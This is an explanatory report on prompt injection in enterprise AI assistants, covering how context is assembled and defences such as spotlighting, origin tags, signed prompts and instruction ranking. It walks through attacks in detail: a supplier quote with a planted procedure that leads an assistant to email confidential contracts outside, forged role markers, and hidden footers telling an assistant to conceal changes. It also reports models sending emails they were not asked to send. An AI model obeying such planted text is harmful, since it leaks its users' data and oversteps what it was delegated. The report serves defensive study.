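# Failures of context assembly, trust and tool calls in enterprise AI systems

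## How an enterprise assistant assembles context, trusts it and acts on it

An enterprise AI assistant is a program that connects a large language model to a company's documents and software, so that staff can ask questions and hand over tasks in ordinary language. When an employee types a request, the program finds emails, files or database records that seem relevant and passes them to the model with the request. The model replies with an answer or names an action, such as sending an email or changing a record, which the program then performs. An outsider can steer the result by planting text in an email, file or record that the program retrieves. This is possible because the program combines text from different sources without distinguishing between them, trusts the text it retrieves, and performs the actions the model names without checking whether someone with the authority to order them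 did so.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a well-known example. According to Microsoft, when a user enters a prompt in an application such as Word, Copilot adds company material to it, a step Microsoft calls grounding, and then sends the enlarged prompt to the language model. The material, such as emails, chats, documents and meetings, comes through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to a company's data in Microsoft's services. Companies can extend the search to other sources. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365*, an older trade article, mentions Salesforce, SQL databases, local file shares and public websites.

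This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software turns the request into a search and copies the best-matching passages into the prompt. It usually selects passages by their similarity to the request, regardless of who wrote them, unless a developer adds a rule that considers the author. Copilot can retrieve only what the signed-in user has permission to open, which keeps one employee from reading another's files through the assistant. This limit does not protect against a hostile email in the user's own mailbox, because the user has permission to open it.

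The orchestration layer, which many research papers call the harness, is the software around the model that gathers text, runs tools and passes on the results. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* calls it the Copilot orchestrator, which receives the prompt, coordinates safety checks and logs the interaction for audit. The context is everything this layer gives the model for one step, including instructions, conversation, retrieved text, tool results and tool descriptions. Joining these pieces is called context assembly.

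### What the model receives

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, rather than as separate documents. Tokens are whole numbers that each stand for a word or a fragment of a word. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, software translates the text of the prompt into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software translates those back into text (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). A chat appears on screen as a list of messages, but it is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who use open models. A template turns the list into that sequence and inserts control tokens to mark where each message begins and who is speaking. These markers are a convention that each model learns in training. The guide gives the example of two models that were developed from the same earlier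 model but use different markers, and says that either would perform far worse with the wrong set.

Markers label each message with a role. OpenAI documents five roles for its open-weight gpt-oss models. The system role carries settings such as the current date and the amount of reasoning. The developer role carries the application developer's instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The user role carries the request, the assistant role carries the model's output, and the tool role carries tool results. If instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked role, in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) counts four roles at Anthropic and Google, with slightly different names but a comparable ranking.

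Roles therefore only partly solve the problem of mixed sources. A role shows which channel a text came through, not who wrote it, so a contract from the legal department and a brochure from a stranger both reach the model as tool output if the same search tool found them. And if the orchestration layer pastes retrieved text into the user's message, the role no longer separates the user's words from the retrieved text.

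The other limit lies inside the model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The classifier gave the passages in which the model reasons to itself an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when all markers were removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was wrapped in user markers. In that last case, it gave the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text.

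So in this model the style of a passage outweighed its label. The detailed figures come from a single conversation, though Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models when they put text written like a user's message under the tool marker. The figures also measure internal activity, not behaviour, and a model could misidentify a text internally but still decline to act on it. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a marker reliably separates tool text from user text.

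### The loop from context to action

An assistant that only answers questions runs the model once. An agent runs it repeatedly and lets it use tools between runs. A tool call is structured text in which the model names a function and gives its arguments. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the model produces the name of a weather function, the city as its argument and a special token that signals a call. Generation then stops. The orchestration layer, rather than the model, runs the function and adds the result to the context as a tool message, and the model continues from the longer text.

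Li and colleagues write this loop as two equations:

$$T_i = M(C_i; \mathcal{T})$$

$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \mathrm{exec}(T_i; E)$$

$i$ counts the rounds, $C_i$ is the context in round $i$, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of available tools, and $M$ is the model, which chooses the tool calls $T_i$. The function exec represents the orchestration layer running those calls in the environment $E$, the company's systems. The second line adds the results to the context for the next round. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

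The first line of the equations has no term for who wrote each part of $C_i$, so anything in the context can affect which action is chosen. The second line only adds to the context, so text that entered in round 2 is still there in round 9. Bolin confirms that in Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, partly so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. An agent may make hundreds of calls in one turn, and when the context approaches the model's maximum length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that represents the conversation so far.

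The equations leave out any steps between the model's choice and its execution. Li and colleagues note that an agent may do other things there, such as control access or ask the user for approval. Whether it does depends on the product and the tool. Codex has a sandbox, which restricts file and network access, but Bolin states that it covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from outside servers connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for plugging tools into agents, "are responsible for enforcing their own guardrails". If the developer and the tool supplier both expect the agent to check a call, it can easily go unchecked.

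### Prompt injection and the comparison with SQL

Prompt injection is an attack in which an assistant follows text from a less trusted party as if it were an instruction from a more trusted one. In direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's rules. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the assistant but places instructions in content that it will later retrieve and process for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a file. Indirect injection matters more for enterprise assistants because much of their work is reading other people's documents.

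*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens (2026)* includes 100 test tasks in which an honest user makes a reasonable request about a document. In one type, the document is an audit memo or similar record with a hidden footer that reverses the documented decision and tells the assistant not to mention the change. In another, the user asks the assistant to delete a particular cache file, but the document replaces that target with a source-code file. In a third, a status report truthfully describes a deployment as healthy, but is followed by text telling the assistant to pretend that the check failed and therefore undo the deployment.

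Many security engineers take this for a new version of SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a developer builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into the text of a command, the database interprets any SQL syntax in the input as part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the command with a placeholder and sends the input separately as the placeholder's value, so the database never interprets the input as an instruction.

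In December 2025 the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warns against comparing the two attacks. He argues that a parameterised query prevents SQL injection because a database handles data and instructions differently. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to prefer instructions over data, or marking which parts are data, adds a distinction to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

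Message roles resemble parameterised queries at the interface, where the developer's instructions go into one field and the retrieved text into another. Software can also make sure that text in a document never turns into a real control token, because these tokens have their own numbers. But the fields then merge into one sequence, and keeping them separate depends on what the model has learned to do with the markers. The gardening experiment suggests that this separation can be weak, so an attacker does not need to forge a marker if writing in the right tone has the same effect.

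David C's "may" is still an important qualification, because his argument about current models gives a reason to expect failures but does not measure how often they occur. He accepts that marking data sections can make an attack harder. He is more critical of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can rephrase endlessly, and he advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

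David C proposes treating the model as a confused deputy, a program with authority of its own that someone without that authority induces to act for them. A developer can repair the program in the classical case, but he regards language models as "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that an attacker may get to use any tool they connect, and to rely on ordinary code to constrain what the system can do. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

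### A purchasing assistant, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer's purchasing assistant can open supplier quotes, search the company's confidential contracts and send email. A buyer asks it to compare three new packaging quotes with what the company pays today and to email a summary to her manager. One of the suppliers wants to see its competitors' prices. Among the delivery terms in its quote, it has included an instruction, worded as a compliance rule, for whoever processes the quote to collect the existing contracts and send them to an outside address for verification.

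In round 1, the context holds the company's instructions, the descriptions of the three tools and the buyer's request. The model correctly calls the tool that opens quotes. The orchestration layer runs the call and adds all three quotes to the context, so $C_2$ contains the false procedure. The first defect takes effect here, because the context may record that a tool returned this text, but not that a supplier wrote it. The company's real purchasing manual would have arrived under the same role.

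The second defect is that the orchestration layer passes on the quote without limiting what the model may use it for. A supplier is a proper source for its own prices but not for the company's procedures, and no component makes that distinction. In round 2 the model calls the contract search. The call looks innocent because the buyer's comparison needs current prices too. Only its breadth might make a careful observer suspicious, since it covers every contract instead of just those for packaging. The contracts are then added to the context, which also contains the quote's request for them.

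In round 3, the model requests a call to the email function, with the contracts as the content and the outside address as the recipient. The call is well formed and the orchestration layer runs it, which is the third defect. Checking the buyer's permissions for each tool would not have stopped the call, because she is allowed to read the contracts and to write to suppliers. The assistant has become a confused deputy, using her access on behalf of a supplier who has none. It can still send the manager a correct summary afterwards, and the buyer may notice nothing.

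Researchers already test agents on situations close to this one. *APPA (2026)*, a paper on controlling the flow of information through agents, includes a task in which an assistant can access personnel records, a public forum and email. The user asks only for a summary of a forum thread, but the thread contains an instruction to send personnel records to an attacker's address. In a companion task, the assistant must review the same thread, file a compliance note and send a routine update to the whole company. A defence that prevents the leak by blocking all email would fail this second task.

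Four remedies are under discussion, and each acts at a different point in the purchasing assistant's loop:

| Remedy | Point in the loop | In the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| Origin tag: a label recording which source a piece of context came from | When the quote joins $C_2$ | Records that an outside supplier wrote the sentence |
| Instruction priority: a more trusted source prevails in a conflict | Inside $M$, as the model processes $C_2$ | The model gives the sentence no authority and carries on with the comparison |
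| Influence tracking: anything derived from untrusted or confidential data keeps its label | From $C_2$ to the arguments of $T_3$ | The software sees an address from a supplier's text and content from confidential contracts, and holds the email |
| Privilege check: ordinary code tests whether this caller may perform this action on this resource | Between $T_3$ and exec | The code tests whether the buyer may send these contracts to this recipient |

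An origin tag has an effect only if the model takes it into account or later code uses it. Instruction priority would prevent the model from making the harmful call, provided the model behaves as trained. Influence tracking and privilege checks are meant to prevent the resulting harm even if the model has already gone wrong.

### Where the repair belongs

Researchers disagree about whether defences should rely mainly on the model's reading of its input, the software that feeds the model, or the authority behind its actions. Li and colleagues report that major providers have taken the first approach to the extent that they train their models to prioritise instructions from higher roles. Ye and colleagues doubt that this training has taught models to recognise roles. They think current models mostly recognise attacks resembling those seen in training, which would explain why models score well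 on tests but fail against determined human testers. They still locate the fault in the model, and think that one that recognised roles reliably would resist unfamiliar attacks.

Li and colleagues examined the orchestration software of twelve widely used agents and found no uniform practice for deciding which sources to load and which role to give each one. Even a model that followed the ranking of roles perfectly would obey a hostile instruction if the software had placed it in a high-ranking role.

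David C emphasizes authority. He cites with approval a rule from a public exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the purchasing assistant would have a supplier's privileges after opening the quotes and could not search the contracts. This would stop the attack but also prevent the buyer's comparison. A developer would have to split the task, for instance by collecting contract prices before any quote enters the context.

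The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the available defences intervene at different layers and that their results are not directly comparable. A trained model and a model behind a privilege check can both have a low rate of successful attacks, but the two rates may reflect different attacks and different amounts of lost work.

A more basic objection is to the idea that instructions and data should be kept apart at all. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) points out that much legitimate business is done through documents that tell people what to do. For example, an emailed request for a travel refund may state that the head of department has approved it. This is a factual claim rather than a hidden command, so what matters is whether it is true. A system that blocks all influence from outside text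 will ignore the approval even when it is genuine.

Their experiment resembles the purchasing case. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, including one about a supplier agreement. The emails in each pair differ by a single clause. One version claims that company policy has already authorised the reader's email assistant to send an acknowledgement, while the other says only that an automatic reply would be fine. Two commercial-style filters, Meta's Prompt Guard and its successor, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. These scores are weaker evidence against the filters than they seem, because the filters were given only the email, and the answer depends on what the user had authorised.

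In the test of the models, when the user had asked only for a summary, the correct response was to send no replies. The open model Llama-3.3-70B replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false authorisation and 49.8% of those without it, so the claim of authority added only about four percentage points to an already high failure rate. A version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection replied more often, to 88.2% and 85.1%. Both are older models, the reply was harmless, and the instructions allowed action in line with verifiable company policy, which left some room for doubt. Still, training against prompt injection had not made the model keep to the task its user had delegated.

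Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use this to argue, in what they describe as an informal argument, that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can always supply a false statement that would make the action proper if it were true, and the agent lacks the evidence to tell whether it is true when it has to decide. The argument is strongest where no such evidence exists. A company often does have it, in a register of approvals or a list of permitted recipients that no supplier can edit. If the purchasing assistant's software checks that list before it sends the contracts, the model no longer has to judge whether the sentence in the quote is true. Someone still has to decide whether to believe the document when no record covers the request.

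## The case for marking the origin of every piece of context

Supporters of origin tags blame context assembly. The origin of a text is usually available to the orchestration layer, which fetches it from a specific mailbox, folder or web address. The layer then discards this information when it joins everything into one input, so the model has to infer from the wording which parts to obey. Programmers have fixed the same defect in other systems by changing how the pieces were joined.

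### How joining text loses its origin

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, give the example of a company that screens job applications with a language model. Its program holds a template, which consists of an instruction to score the applicant against the job requirements and a gap for the résumé. For each applicant, the program copies the résumé into the gap and sends the whole text to the model. Simple applications often separate the parts with fixed headings. If $s$ is the developer's instruction, $d$ is the document, and $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the headings for the instruction, the data and the response, the template computes

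$$x = h_1 \,\Vert\, s \,\Vert\, h_2 \,\Vert\, d \,\Vert\, h_3$$

where $\Vert$ means placing one text directly after another. Nobody can reliably reverse this operation from $x$ alone. If the document contains the same characters as one of the headings, more than one combination of instruction and document could have produced the same $x$.

An attacker can exploit this ambiguity. In one attack that Chen and colleagues describe, the document contains a copy of the response heading, an invented answer, a copy of the instruction heading and then the attacker's instruction, so the input looks like a finished task followed by a new one. The attack works best when the copied headings match the application's exactly, and Chen and colleagues assume the attacker knows the exact wording.

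Chen and colleagues compare the problem to early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a 2600-hertz tone on the line that carried the conversation. Callers who played the tone into the handset could make free calls. Web pages that mix text with scripts, and command lines that mix program names with arguments, have had the same weakness as the SQL queries described earlier. In each case the most robust fix was to supply commands and data separately, and Chen and colleagues want the same change in the interface to language models.

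In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) also draw on telephone history, but consider language models harder to protect. Telephone engineers could put control tones at frequencies that speech does not reach, which stopped speech from triggering them accidentally but did not stop fraud. Language models receive both instructions and documents as ordinary text. The lasting solution for telephones was a separate signalling network, and Hines and colleagues see no straightforward equivalent in current model architectures.

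*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, claims to prove that a model cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection if it represents instructions and data in the same way and nothing enforces a separation between them. Such a model cannot reliably recover where a text came from, untrusted text enters the computation that controls its behaviour, and no finite amount of training covers every possible rewording of an attack. Because the claim is only about perfect prevention, it does not establish how often a well-trained model would fail. The paper concludes that developers should separate instructions from data in the architecture itself, and compares the task to the decades of work on buffer overflows, memory errors that programmers contained only by adopting safer languages.

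### What sanitising can remove

Sanitising means removing or neutralising parts of a text before it enters the context. Hidden text is the easiest target. An applicant can add an instruction to a résumé in a font too small for a recruiter to notice, and web pages can carry comments or invisible characters that a browser never displays. Software can extract only the text that a person would see. It can also convert unusual characters to their standard forms and decode disguised passages. The framework in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) does both to users' messages before inspecting them. These steps bring what the model reads closer to what the employee sees. They would not help the purchasing assistant from the earlier example, because the supplier's false procedure is visible among the delivery terms.

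Forged role markers are another good target, since such markers rarely belong in legitimate documents. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which attackers wrapped their instruction in the model's own chat template, and the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, rose from 5.18% to 32.05%. The tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, can encode a forged marker as the single control token that the model saw at every genuine message boundary in training, or as several ordinary tokens, like any other text. Both versions decode to identical characters, so a log of the text does not show the difference. Whoever runs the tokenizer, not the attacker, chooses which encoding to use.

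Zhan and colleagues compared the effect of encoding a forged message with control tokens and with ordinary tokens. They placed a block inside a tool result that closed the tool message, opened a system message containing the attacker's instruction and then reopened the user's message. Because ordinary encoding makes the input longer, they padded the control-token version to the same length. On three of four families of open models, ordinary encoding lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. On the fourth, represented by Qwen3-8B, the rate fell by only 8 points, because the model detected the forged message from its text while reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the reduction grew to 50 points.

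This qualifies Ye and colleagues' finding that a passage's style can outweigh its marker. In several models, a genuine control token gives text a great deal of authority, so it is worth keeping such tokens out of documents. The Qwen result shows that the remaining words may still be enough to give the text authority after the tokens are removed.

An attacker also has a way around this defence. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and some ordinary tokens have vectors close to that of a control token. Zhan and colleagues found such tokens in three of the four families, and on Llama-3.1 the nearest one restored the attack. The defence's standard setting in Hugging Face's software also has a gap, because it covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. It misses the markers around tool output in 33 of 67 distinct configurations, which serve 255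 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models. A developer who has switched it on may therefore still have left open the channel through which retrieved documents arrive.

Lists of forbidden phrases are much weaker because, as David C warned, attackers can rephrase a request endlessly. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) gives the example of a demand to steal credentials reworded as a request to locate authentication files for a security audit, which a real auditor might also write. Ahmed and colleagues combined a phrase list with a trained classifier and further checks, but 32 of 284 test attacks still got through. Twelve of these used wording that neither the list nor the classifier recognised. Eight came in retrieved documents that suggested something without commanding it, such as an FAQ answer that ended with a bracketed remark recommending a different style of reply.

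A longer list would also catch more of the legitimate instructions in business documents. Hines and colleagues warn that a model may carry these out by accident even when nobody intended an attack.

### Marking text in the prompt

If software cannot find every hostile sentence, it can instead mark all text from outside. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested this method, which they call spotlighting, in 2024 and described three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document and tells the model to obey nothing between them. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a special character, so that the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding rewrites the document in a scheme such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and asks the model to decode it.

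They tested the methods on 1,000 artificial documents, each with an instruction to ignore the task and reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded without a defence when the task was to summarise the document. A plain warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking cut it to about 3%, or 8% when the task was to answer questions about the document. With datamarking on GPT-4, the rate for questions was 1%. Encoding did best, with 0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

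The encoding figures overstate how well the defense works. GPT-3.5-Turbo became much worse at ordinary language tasks when it had to read encoded text, so it may have ignored some attacks only because it could not decode them. GPT-4 handled encoded text well, and Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the strongest models. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* also describes Base64 as effective but harmful to some tasks, and proposes using several encodings together. The test behind the encoding figures was also lenient, because an attack counted as successful only if it took over the whole reply. If the model wrote a summary that also mentioned the keyword, the attack counted as a failure.

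Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters in practice, because an attacker who learns the symbols can copy them. They recommend choosing the mark at random for each request. With $N$ possible characters and a mark of $k$ characters, an attacker guesses correctly with probability $1/N^k$, so five characters from a set of 20 give one chance in 3.2 million. An encoding needs similar care, because if the software uses a simple letter substitution, an attacker can write nonsense that the substitution turns into a readable command.

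It is less clear why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues say they do not fully understand it but suspect that the marks help the model tell the sources apart. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, suggests a different explanation. Google DeepMind inserted a mark every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of an email, and found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an attack. If so, the marks disrupt the attack more than they help the model identify where the text came from. Microsoft (2025) still lists spotlighting as one preventive layer in a larger set of defences.

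Chen and colleagues' structured queries go further by changing the model as well as the prompt. The developer supplies the instruction and the data separately. A program called the front end joins them with reserved separator tokens and deletes text from the data that could disrupt the format. Chen and colleagues also trained the model to ignore instructions in the data, an early form of the training on conflicts between sources that large providers now use. In tests on Llama and Mistral models, every attack written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time, and the models lost little or no general usefulness.

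Automated attacks succeeded more often. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that uses a model's internal calculations to search for an effective string of characters, succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended Llama model and 58% of the time against the defended one. The front end had kept the attacker from copying the separators, so the defended model had a reliable sign of which text was data, but it still followed instructions in that text.

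### Tags that name the source

Separating instructions from data gives a model only two categories. An enterprise assistant needs more, because its documents differ in authority. Suppose the purchasing assistant has opened a page of the company's purchasing manual as well as the supplier's quote:

| Text in the context | Recorded without origin tags | Recorded with origin tags |
|---|---|---|
| Company's instructions to the assistant | Developer message | Company, as operator |
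| Request to compare the quotes | User message | Signed-in buyer |
| Page of the purchasing manual | Tool result | Company's purchasing department |
| Prices in the quote | Tool result | Outside supplier |
| False verification procedure in the same quote | Tool result | Outside supplier |

With origin tags, the company can apply a rule that only its own departments may set procedures. The prices and the false procedure have the same tag because the same supplier wrote both, so a rule that discards everything from suppliers would discard the prices as well.

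Ahmed and colleagues built such tags into a framework for chatbots that answer from a collection of documents. Their software labels each piece of context as coming from the operator, the document search or the user, in descending order of rank. The system prompt directs the model to refuse an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked source. A scanner also checks each retrieved passage for known attack phrases and removes or flags suspicious ones.

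That order may suit a public chatbot, where the company writes the documents and the users are strangers. In the purchasing case, it would rank the supplier's quote above the buyer's request. The order is risky even for a chatbot if the collection includes product reviews or support tickets, which Ahmed and colleagues themselves list as attack routes.

They tested the framework on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The tags and scanner together lowered the average attack success rate from 71.4% to 51.8%. Also screening users' messages and checking the model's replies lowered it to 11.3%. The paper reports no figure for the tags alone, and only 100 of the 284 test attacks came through retrieved documents. Its account of its data is also inconsistent, since the sources it describes add up to 2,240 attacks while its table lists 2,840. Still, the modest effect of the tags and scanner is what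 one would expect when a model has never been trained to follow the tags. The tags are also ordinary text, so an attacker could write the operator's tag inside a document unless the software removes it.

Cryptography can prevent that kind of forgery. Rajagopalan and Rao propose authenticated prompts, in which each instruction is a record with five main parts:

$$P = (\text{text},\ \text{id},\ \text{parent},\ \text{policy},\ \sigma)$$

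The parent is the instruction from which the agent derived this one. The policy lists the resources the instruction may and may not use, and $\sigma$ is a digital signature over the other parts, so any later change can be detected. Every derived instruction also includes the user's original request. Its policy combines those of its parent, the tool and the organisation, so the instruction may use a resource only if all three policies allow it and none forbids it. An agent therefore cannot gain permissions by generating more instructions for itself.

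Authenticated context applies the same idea to the agent's accumulated history. After each operation, the system computes

$$H_{n+1} = \mathrm{SHA256}(H_n \,\Vert\, \sigma_{\text{inv}} \,\Vert\, \text{result})$$

where $\sigma_{\text{inv}}$ is the signature on the request that authorised the operation. SHA256 is a function that turns any input into a short fingerprint, which is practically impossible to reproduce from a different input. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so if someone inserts a false entry into the history, the later fingerprints no longer match. Ordinary code checks the signatures and policies before it runs a tool.

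This method protects the record of where a text came from, but does not make the text trustworthy. The purchasing assistant receives the supplier's quote, including the false procedure, as the genuine result of a properly signed request, so the system would correctly record where it came from. The system would stop the harmful email only if the buyer's policy already prohibited sending contracts to outside addresses. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method cannot determine whether a policy is complete and does not prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

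They also report that the system detected 100% of attacks in six categories with no false alarms. This evidence is thin because the paper describes only representative attacks and leaves the full evaluation to appendices to be released on acceptance. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the method extends.

### Carrying the origin into the model's computation

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) moves the tag from the prompt into the model. In its Provenance-Aware Transformer, each token belongs to one of four rings, a term from operating systems, where rings separate programs with different privileges. Ring 0 holds the operator's instructions, Ring 1 the assistant's own earlier output, Ring 2 the user's input and other permitted content, and Ring 3 untrusted external text. The application assigns the rings according to where the text came from, without judging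 what it means.

A language model begins by converting each token into a vector called an embedding. The new design adds a second vector for the ring:

$$\mathbf{x}_i = \mathbf{w}(t_i) + \alpha\,\mathbf{o}(r_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}(t_i)$ is the usual vector for the token $t_i$, and $\mathbf{o}(r_i)$ is the vector for its ring $r_i$, one of four learned vectors called origin embeddings. So the same word enters the model as a slightly different vector depending on who supplied it. The model's next step rescales every vector, which could weaken an origin signal that is small compared with the token's own. Training can strengthen the signal by adjusting the learned scale $\alpha$, which starts at 0.1.

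The main protection lies in attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from earlier ones. For every pair of tokens, the model computes a score for how much token $i$ should draw from token $j$. An ordinary score depends only on content. Zhang and colleagues add a term that depends on the two rings:

$$a_{ij} = c_{ij} + B(r_i, r_j)$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the ordinary score, which measures how well a vector for token $i$ matches a vector for token $j$ by dividing their dot product by the square root of the number of entries in each. $B$ is a table of 16 learned numbers. Before the final stage of training, the entries for the assistant's and the user's tokens drawing on external ones are set to a large negative value $-\delta$, and all others to zero. The user's tokens need the restriction because they could otherwise pick up the external text and pass it on to the assistant.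 Since the model turns scores into weights with an exponential function, the added term multiplies the unadjusted weight by $e^{-\delta}$. If $\delta$ were 5, an external token would count about 1/150 as much as before.

Zhang and colleagues add these parts to existing models and train them in two stages. The first uses 105,000 ordinary examples of conversation, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming to get the models used to the new signals. The second uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain a planted instruction that the model must ignore. Obeying a planted instruction would make the model output a particular piece of text, so a program can check whether it obeyed. Models trained without the first stage resisted attacks just as well but gave much worse answers.

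They tested four open models on held-out examples of the same kind and on three other collections of attacks. The largest of these, PI-Attack, has 8,256 examples of tasks such as spotting spam. The comparison includes models with the same training but no origin components. For usefulness, another language model compared answers to 805 general prompts with those of the original model, and a win rate of 50% means equal quality:

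| Base model | PI-Attack success: original model | Same training, no origin components | With origin components | Win rate with origin components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 33.79% | 13.90% | 0.05% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 21.30% | 2.32% | 0.03% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.83% | 3.74% | 0.00% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.58% | 17.77% | 0.03% | 42.7% |

No attack succeeded against the full design on the other two outside collections, and fewer than 1% succeeded on the held-out examples. Zhang and colleagues also tested the LLaMA model with white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see the model's weights and calculations. One of these, GCG, succeeded 50.71% of the time against the original model, 3.19% after the same training without origin components, and 1.44% against the full design, so most of the reduction came from training. The reason to add the components is clearer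 with a second attack, NeuExe, which succeeded 48.44% of the time against the original, 19.69% after training alone, and 1.56% against the full design. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for this attack, 47.81% and 0.87%, without explaining the difference.

All of these results come from the developers' own tests, on models with at most 8 billion parameters. The white-box attacks searched for a single string that would work across many examples, so an attacker who tailors a string to one document may do better. Ye and colleagues note that adaptive attacks, which a tester revises until they work against a known defence, often approach 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

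The labelling raises a more serious doubt. In the training examples and the held-out test, only the planted instruction is labelled Ring 3, while the document around it is labelled Ring 2, so the labels mark exactly which words the model should ignore. A company's software would rarely have that information. It can record that a quote came from a supplier, but to label a hostile sentence inside the quote, it would first have to find that sentence, which is the problem the tags were supposed to avoid.

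If the purchasing assistant put the whole quote in Ring 3, the model would largely disregard the prices along with the false procedure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate external content as strongly as it suppresses attacks. Their usefulness test would not detect this problem, because its general prompts can be answered without an external document. Moving the quote to Ring 2 would make both the prices and the false procedure readable again. Zhang and colleagues suggest using finer rings, or combining weaker suppression with a detector, but have not tested either.

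One of their experiments tested whether origin labels work without the attention term that acts on them. They set that term to zero in the finished models but left the origin embeddings in place, so every token still carried its ring. For LLaMA-3-8B, the attack success rate rose to between 67.56% and 89.66% on the three outside collections, far above the original model's 17.22% to 24.14%. Correct labels alone did not stop the attacks in this test, although a model trained from the start with only the embeddings might do better, because this one had learned to rely on the attention term.

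Tags outside the model have the same weakness. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that labels can end up "merely decorative", and suggests either training models to respect them or having an external program decide which content may authorise an action. If the model ignores the supplier's tag and the code that sends the email never reads it, the contracts still leave the company, even when the tag survives every step of the orchestration layer.

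## The case for training models to rank instructions by source

Origin tags matter only if something acts on them, and the large developers want the model to do so. They reason that an assistant has to read untrusted text to be useful. The buyer in the purchasing example cannot get a comparison from an assistant that refuses to open the quotes. The model therefore has to read the whole quote without taking a supplier's sentence about procedure as an order. Developers train it to do this using a ranking of sources, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy.

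Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) argue in *IH-Challenge* that putting the ranking in the model has a further advantage, because one policy then covers several kinds of misuse. A user may try to talk the model out of its safety rules or extract the company's confidential instructions, and a stranger may hide a command in a web page. In each case, a request from a lower-ranked source conflicts with an instruction from a higher-ranked one. A filter has to anticipate the wording of each attack, whereas a model that had really learned the ranking would only have to recognise where an instruction came from and whether it conflicts with a higher-ranked one.

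### The orderings that developers publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, gives instructions five levels of authority. Root rules come only from the document itself, and nobody can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI but can vary between products. Developers' instructions rank next, followed by users' instructions. Guidelines come last, and the model may drop them when the context suggests it. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies, even if nobody explicitly lifts it.

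Tool results, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or otherwise untrusted text in anyone's message have no authority by default. The model should ignore instructions in such text unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates authority to it. For example, if a company tells its assistant to follow the purchasing manual, the assistant should follow the manual's procedures even though it reads them through a tool.

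In one of OpenAI's examples of delegation going wrong, a user asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page. The assistant should notice that the altered instructions would switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access, and ask the user before changing anything. More generally, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards asking for confirmation before an action that could have serious consequences when it is unclear where an instruction came from.

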